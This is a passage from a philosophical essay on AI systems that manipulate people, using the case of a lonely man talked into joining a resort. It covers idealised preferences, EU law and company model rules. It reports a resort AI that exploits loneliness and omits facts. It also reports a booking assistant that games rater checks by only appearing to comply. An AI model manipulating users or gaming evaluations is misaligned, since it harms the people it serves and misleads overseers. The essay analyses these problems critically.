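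Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that wouldn't have this incentive. Given any series of requests, it would prefer to carry them out well. But it would treat different series of requests as incomparable, meaning that it would neither prefer one to another nor consider them equally good. The difference between 5 for looking for friends and 9 for booking the resort would therefore give it no reason to steer the man. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. The design also wouldn't restrain a company that deliberately trains its system to sell bookings.

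#### Who agrees on the norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. These would differ between systems, just as the rules for self-driving cars differ from those for chatbots. A simple vote wouldn't always be fair. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes stories using copyrighted characters, but the copyright owners might reasonably claim a veto.

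Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the objection that people won't agree by arguing that people can often agree on rules even when they disagree about what makes a life good. For example, a hedonist and an objective list theorist could both accept that an enrolment system must not lie. When a system affects only its own user, people who disagree can also use different systems. Where people don't actually agree, designers could use the rules that people *would* agree to.

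Appealing to what people would agree to is the weakest of these answers, because somebody has to work out what they would agree to. The resort company will probably conclude that reasonable people would accept its sales methods. This danger is smaller for a rule against lying, which nearly everyone already accepts, than for a rule about which facts a system must volunteer.

A second objection is that defining manipulation raises the original problem again. A good assistant is supposed to let people's values change in acceptable ways, but philosophers disagree about which ways are acceptable, just as they disagree about what manipulation is. Norms can reduce this difficulty, because people who can't define manipulation can still agree that a system must tell users who pays for it and must not pretend to be human. Such rules won't prevent every kind of manipulation, because a system can follow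 them and still present facts selectively.

Norms can also change, and AI systems may help to change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods for assuming that values stay the same, whether the methods use one fixed set of values for everybody or adapt to each user's current preferences. A society's values shift as generations replace each other and conditions change. People's choices can also become more alike when a system's recommendations affect the data that developers use to train it next. If most people discuss right and wrong with similar chatbots, their later agreement on a norm might partly reflect what the chatbots told them.

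*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran, also from 2026, to treat alignment as the problem of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". An advantage of this approach is that designers can't ignore influence by assuming fixed preferences. They still need a view about which influence is acceptable. Demanding no influence at all would be unreasonable, since even an honest answer to a question can change what someone wants.

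Finally, a developer has to teach a system the agreed norms, probably by rewarding answers that raters judge to comply with them. A system can then score well by only appearing to comply, as the booking assistant did when it stopped lying and began to discourage people from travelling. This is a smaller version of Armstrong's marketing world. Raters will catch this more often if the norms concern things they can check, such as whether a booking exists, than if they have to judge from a transcript whether the system respected someone's values.

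## What a society may do about a manipulated choice

Better norms for AI systems would come too late for the persuaded guest, who has already signed up for the resort. His family, and perhaps a court, must decide what to do about his signature. They could go by what he would want if nobody had manipulated him, or help him choose again under better conditions. To protect the next lonely man who visits the website, legislators could restrict the company's methods or prevent it from offering the resort.

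### Going by what he would want if he knew more

Railton (1986) gives an influential account of idealised preferences in *Moral Realism*. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings who makes no mistakes in reasoning. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position, because his own needs differ from Lonnie's. For example, he doesn't need more information. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids in Lonnie's position, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though Lonnie finds the idea unpleasant.

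The persuaded guest's informed self would know what the company's system left out, including that most residents lose touch with their old friends within two years. If that informed self would still want the guest to go, signing happens to be in the guest's interests. If not, Railton's account implies that the resort is bad for the guest, however much he wants it now.

David Enoch doubts that people who think our wishes determine what is good for us have any reason to improve those wishes first. As *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) explains, Enoch compares a wish to a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the watch can show the wrong time. If the watch determined the time, its reading would be right even with a failing battery. Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. Tasters clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to the ice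 cream and not to leftover toothpaste, which is sensible even if a flavour is best for someone only because she likes it. Information similarly makes a person's wish a response to what the option is really like. This is a good reason to correct the guest's picture of the resort, but a much weaker reason to ask what he would want if he were wiser or braver.

#### Comparing whole lives

Judging a whole way of life is much harder than correcting a mistake about milk. Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could do it reliably, and the writer Gwern summarises the argument in *Against Utilitarianism*. To know what each life is like from the inside, the adviser apparently has to live it. If he lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, he won't experience an idle life as someone who has known nothing else would. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he has many separate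 judgments and no obvious way to combine them.

Gwern replies that an adviser doesn't have to be infallible, since no method of judging lives is infallible. Another reader suggests that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the method less useful for a choice like the guest's. If informed versions of the guest disagree about the resort, his family can't claim that one of them speaks for him.

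Connie Rosati objected that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person being advised. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy that she lacks in order to understand how this makes them feel. She may therefore be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of someone who loves it. Rosati also argued that an adviser able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one would need a personality so changeable that he couldn't have a preference of his own between them. Norlin thinks she shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that he is impossible. Norlin suggests asking only what a person would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing. The guest can certainly understand that residents lose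 their friends, so this more modest standard covers the most important thing the company hid from him.

#### Different routes to different wishes

Another difficulty is that the order in which someone learns things may affect what he ends up wanting. Suppose the guest's informed self must learn what a year at the resort is like and what a year of coaching a children's football team at home is like. If he starts with the resort, he may get used to company that asks nothing of him and find the team a chore, whereas if he starts with the team, he may find the resort pointless. He ends up knowing the same facts either way. In a footnote, Railton says that small changes in belief could add up to full information, with a definite result, only if their order doesn't matter in the end, and he admits that this is "a big 'if'".

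Someone therefore has to choose the route. The guest could choose it himself, but the company's system may have taught him to distrust anyone who hasn't lived at the resort. His informed self can't choose it, because the route determines which informed self there is to ask. An informed self's approval of the route that produced him doesn't solve the problem either, since a thoroughly brainwashed man may believe that brainwashing showed him the truth. If officials choose the route, their own values will affect the result. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems. Preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, so people disagree about them too, and data about people's behaviour can't show which procedure is correct.

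Different routes of reflection might still lead to some of the same conclusions. Perhaps no plausible amount of reflection would lead the guest to want to spend his savings on a place that bores him and that he can never leave. Idealised preferences could then be used to rule out the worst worlds, though not to identify the best one. This is less than Railton hoped for, but it would often be enough to justify a warning.

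#### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of the idea for humanity as a whole. He wanted a future superintelligent AI to start from what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

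Yudkowsky knew that such predictions can go wrong, and named three warning signs. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict or could go several ways. *Muddle* means that they contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now. He thought all three should make an AI much more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay he decided that such a fixed rule might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo, so he no longer insisted on building it in at the start.

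The persuaded guest might ask why the AI should consult humanity and not just him. Yudkowsky answered that rules giving every individual the final say might be impossible to change later, even if the programmers had got them wrong. He also worried about infants, who have no present wish to become adults. He recognised the danger of majority tyranny and suggested that people's extrapolated wishes should settle a few background rules, not every detail of individual lives. But the programmers would still choose the starting point, and he granted that different starting points might lead to different stable results.

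Some recent proposals keep only part of the idea. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims to serve many people and groups with different goals. *Position* (2026) accepts an idealised target but adds limits that no extrapolated wish can override. The AI could not deceive anyone, even if it concluded that wiser people would approve of a well-meant deception. Such a limit would protect the guest from a second manipulator who claims to be undoing the work of the first.

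Taking a manipulated person's later approval as a guide would not solve the problem either. In a discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky points out that he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, and that he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give him some. *Constructive Alignment* proposes judging what happens to a person by whether he endorses it at the time of evaluation, and accepts that the verdict can depend on when that is. The guest might endorse the resort after one year and regret it after six, so a company that could choose when to ask him would ask after one year.

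Yudkowsky did not think people should treat each other this way. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting a friend's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for the friend's own good. He made exceptions, such as for parents and children, and he thought a genie that warned Fred and then granted a fatal wish would be little better than a murderer. The guest's brother isn't a genie, so he can offer his idea of what the guest would want as advice and test it by telling the guest what the company left out.

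### Giving him a chance to choose again

A society can improve the conditions of a choice without deciding what people should choose. The most useful measures for the resort are a cooling-off period, a trial stay, contact with people who have left and a guaranteed way out, each of which catches different mistakes.

A cooling-off period shows which wishes fade when the persuasion stops. European Union law already gives consumers who buy a timeshare 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, and bars sellers from taking payment during that time. Two weeks may be too short for the persuaded guest. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40 per cent of a chatbot's effect on people's political opinions remained after a month. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, about 65 per cent remains after 14 days, and it falls below 10 per cent after roughly two and a half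 months. The resort's system also talked to the guest for weeks rather than minutes, so its effect could last longer. The company would have to leave him alone throughout the period, or it would just have more time to persuade him.

Suppose the AI system again enrols 90 per cent of the people whom the resort suits and 85 per cent of those it doesn't. After three quiet months, 80 per cent of those who signed in the first group still want to go, but only 30 per cent in the second. Of every 100 people in each group, 72 in the first and about 26 in the second will have signed and kept to their decision. If the groups are the same size, an observer can be about 74 per cent confident that the resort suits someone who still wants to go, compared with 51 per cent from a signature alone. These figures are invented, but they show that waiting can restore much of the evidence that manipulation destroyed.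 Waiting won't help much with the advertised guest, whose wish has lasted twenty-five years.

A trial stay reveals false beliefs about daily life. Three months is long enough to notice bad food, loud neighbours or dull conversation, but not to notice losing old friends or gradually losing interest in everything outside. The company may also treat trial guests unusually well and use the time to learn what would persuade each of them to stay.

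Even an honest trial can mislead someone whose preferences depend on where she is. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. A guest with preferences like these would want to go home at the end of her trial and come back a month later. The resort should therefore ask for a decision only after she has been home for a while, and her friends should compare her answers from both places. If the answers conflict, a longer trial may not resolve the conflict, because she may have no settled preference.

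People who have left know about slow harms that a visitor can't see, but they are no more representative than the people who stay. Suppose 100 people entered five years ago. Of the 70 who stayed, 65 are glad they came, and of the 30 who left, five are. A newcomer will find that 93 per cent are glad if she talks only to residents, and 17 per cent if she talks only to people who left. The figure for everyone who entered is 70 per cent. She would do best to contact a random sample of all 100. The company can make this possible by keeping records and not requiring people who leave to stay silent.

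A guaranteed way out makes a mistaken choice easier to reverse, though it doesn't reveal the mistake in advance. If the company must refund unused years and pay for a few months' rent elsewhere, a resident who is unhappy after two years can afford to leave. The rule also gives the company a reason to enrol people who will want to stay. But suppose it earns $100,000 in profit from a resident who stays for good and loses $30,000 on one who soon leaves. Even if only half stay, it makes an average profit of $35,000 per resident, so refunds weaken the incentive to persuade the wrong people but may not remove it. Refunds also give the company another reason to make residents lose interest in leaving, in which case the guarantee wouldn't help them.

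The main objection to all these measures is that they delay people who already know what they want. The informed guest has done her own research, and a compulsory wait could hold her up for three months with no benefit. Officials might also impose the measures only on communities they dislike.

A law can reduce this burden by letting the guest move in tomorrow but not enforcing her payment until the period ends, so that it restricts the company's contract and not her movements. It can apply the same rule to every contract that takes most of a person's savings, whatever kind of life is on offer. Unusual communities can also choose to adopt waiting periods, since they have good reason to want newcomers who will still value their way of life later. Catholic religious orders require at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before anyone commits for life.

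### Restricting the company and not the guest

None of these measures stops the company from manipulating people. A law could ban the manipulation directly, and would leave the guest free to go wherever he likes. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

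The ban has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was due to apply from August 2026. Such a notice would help the guest if he thought he was writing to a person, but he would not learn from it that the system's purpose was to enrol him.

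The ban covers effects as well as aims, so the resort company can't escape it just by pointing out that nobody told its system to look for lonely people. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or rewards, even if its developer never intended this. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the article means.

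It would be hard to prove that the guest would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors to the website enrolled before the company introduced its system and 20 per cent afterwards. If the two groups of visitors were otherwise similar, the system accounts for three quarters of the later enrolments. A regulator can use these figures to show that the system changes people's decisions, but nobody can tell from them whether it changed this guest's.

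People also disagree about what counts as harm. A hedonist may deny that a cheerful life at the resort harms anyone, while an objective list theorist may insist that it does. A court can avoid this question if a guest has lost his savings, because nearly everyone counts that as a harm. It would have more trouble with a free resort that took only its guests' time.

The Act does little to protect the advertised guest. Under its preamble, ordinary advertising that obeys the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. Another part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerability, but only when it comes from age, disability, or social or economic situation, and loneliness doesn't clearly fit any of these.

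#### What AI companies require of their own models

AI companies have also written rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses. If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The resort's system would fail this test, because it could not comfortably tell the guest that it kept bringing up his loneliness because this raised enrolment. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against its users' interests.

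Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even when it would choose differently, and express any concerns it has. The constitution also distinguishes healthy from unhealthy reliance on Claude partly by what a person would endorse on reflection. This makes a form of idealised preference part of the rule, which raises the question of whose idea of reflection Claude should use.

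OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids a model to steer users toward its own agenda. Under the Spec, steering can include selective emphasis and omitting relevant facts, as well as psychological manipulation. This nearly describes how the resort's system could mislead the guest while saying only true things. But the system serves the resort's agenda rather than its own, so the protection depends on how far OpenAI lets its business customers direct a model. In a 2025 version, OpenAI also committed not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

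Both companies can revise these documents when they like, and a model may not follow the rules written for it. The resort company could also avoid both sets of rules by training a freely available model itself, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Company rules are therefore a useful addition to a law but can't replace it.

#### Rules about tactics and rules about goals

Most of these rules concern methods of persuasion. But an AI system with a hidden goal often doesn't need a list of manipulative tactics to sway people, as Sabour's and Akbulut's teams found, so a ban on guilt trips and false deadlines might leave the guest almost as likely to sign. A better rule would cover what the company trains its system to do. Lawmakers could forbid companies from rewarding a system for signatures when the decision involves most of a person's savings or a permanent move. They could also require the system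 to state its purpose at the start and to answer honestly when asked about drawbacks.

Restricting persuasion can also do harm. The company's system may tell some lonely people about a place where they would be much happier, and a nervous legal department might stop it from doing so. Governments could use a vague ban on manipulation against a religious group or political campaign they dislike. These are good reasons to draft the rules narrowly and to allow open persuasion by people whose interest is known. They are weaker reasons to let a company hide its interest, because it can still make its case after disclosing it. A ban also doesn't help people who have already signed a contract, unless it lets them cancel.

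### Not making the offer

In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* (2002), machines far more intelligent than people provide almost anything an adult asks for, and the law allows any peaceful activity. Someone who briefly loses his temper or his nerve can have his own memory or judgment removed. Nobody may then cure him by force, so his friends cannot help him.

A society could avoid such disasters without forbidding people to change their own minds. The machines could just decline to do it for them. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

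1. Forbidding people to use a power that they have gained by their own efforts takes something away from them.
2. Declining to hand them that power takes nothing away.
3. People who spend years learning how to do something dangerous usually have time to find out why it is dangerous and to reconsider.
4. So a benefactor who cares about people may leave some powers for them to reach by themselves.

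Selling the power in a shop falls between these cases, because the seller profits from giving the buyer something the buyer couldn't have made. The resort is a commercial offer of this kind. Friends who decided to live idly on an island and built the houses themselves would each have had many chances to change their mind, whereas the persuaded guest only had to sign a form.

An offer can also harm people who refuse it, because it can be tiring to keep saying no. A man struggling to make friends in his own town may find it harder if the resort messages him every evening that his room is ready. A perfectly rational person would lose little, since she could consider the offer and then ignore it. Some psychologists have argued that having more options makes people less happy with what they choose, but other researchers have often failed to find this effect. The case for withholding a few powerful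 temptations is therefore stronger than the case for shortening a long list of options.

The third step is doubtful, because years of effort select for talent, money and stubbornness as much as for wisdom. A rich person can hire engineers instead of learning engineering. The people with most to gain from the resort may also be least able to build one. For example, someone in constant pain who needs nursing can't be expected to build an island hospital first.

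The distinction between withholding a power and forbidding it also depends on who else can provide it. A shopkeeper who won't sell spirits leaves her customers free to go next door. If she owns the only shop on an island and nobody has a still, her refusal has the same effect as a ban. A superintelligent AI that controlled most of the world's resources would be in the island shopkeeper's position. Its decision not to offer something could mean that the thing never exists, and people might not even know it was possible.

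So somebody has to decide what to withhold. This decision is easier to abuse than a ban, because people can protest a public ban but not the withholding of an option they have never heard of. For example, the Puritans Mill described had to close the theatres publicly, but a benefactor with similar tastes could keep people away from theatres by never mentioning them.

People would have to know that a superintelligence was benevolent and wise before trusting it to limit what they know. Second-guessing such an AI might be foolish, since it would not have a politician's incentives and would understand the dangers far better than the people it protects. But an AI with bad values would have every reason to claim that it was benevolent too. Withholding options would also make an AI's values harder to check, because people would see only the choices it had approved.

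A benefactor could reduce the danger by publishing a list of what it won't provide, with its reasons. People could then dispute the list, look for another supplier or start developing the thing themselves. They would have to wait longer for what they wanted, but they would still know about it. Refusing to provide powers that would permanently destroy a person's judgment still seems right. Refusing to build a comfortable resort that people can leave is much harder to justify, because anyone who chose it by mistake could go home, and a wrong refusal would deny a good life to everyone it suits.

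### The four residents compared

In every case in the table, residents can leave and most of their savings are at stake. The table gives the most defensible answer for each case and then the point on which the positions still differ.

| | Non-interference | Assistance | Evidential weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informed guest | Others should let her go. Disagreement: Arneson would allow force if she were badly wasting her life. | Nobody owes her the fare, but friends may gladly help. Disagreement: Raz would have public money support more valuable lives. | Strong. Disagreement: for objective list theorists, it mainly shows what she believes is good for her. |
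| The advertised guest | Others should let her go, and may suggest a few months somewhere else first. Disagreement: whether lawmakers should restrict the advertisements. | As for the informed guest, once she has seen some alternatives. Disagreement: whether a want that a seller helped create has a weaker claim. | Moderate. Disagreement: how far the advertisements, and not her own tastes, explain her wish. |
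| The persuaded guest | Others may delay him briefly to correct a mistake, but may not hold him once he understands. Disagreement: whether a waiting period should be compulsory. | His brother may refuse a loan, and the company has no right to insist on the contract. Disagreement: whether he regains a full claim to help if he still wants to go months later. | Almost none at first, and more after a long break from the system. Disagreement: whether an idealised preference can stand in for his own. |
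| The native | Others should let her stay or leave. Disagreement: whether an upbringing that punished questions makes her less autonomous. | Others should offer her training and a year outside, with a guaranteed return. Disagreement: who should pay, and how much schooling her parents may refuse. | Weak until she has tried another life. Disagreement: whether to judge her wish by its history or by what it is a wish for. |
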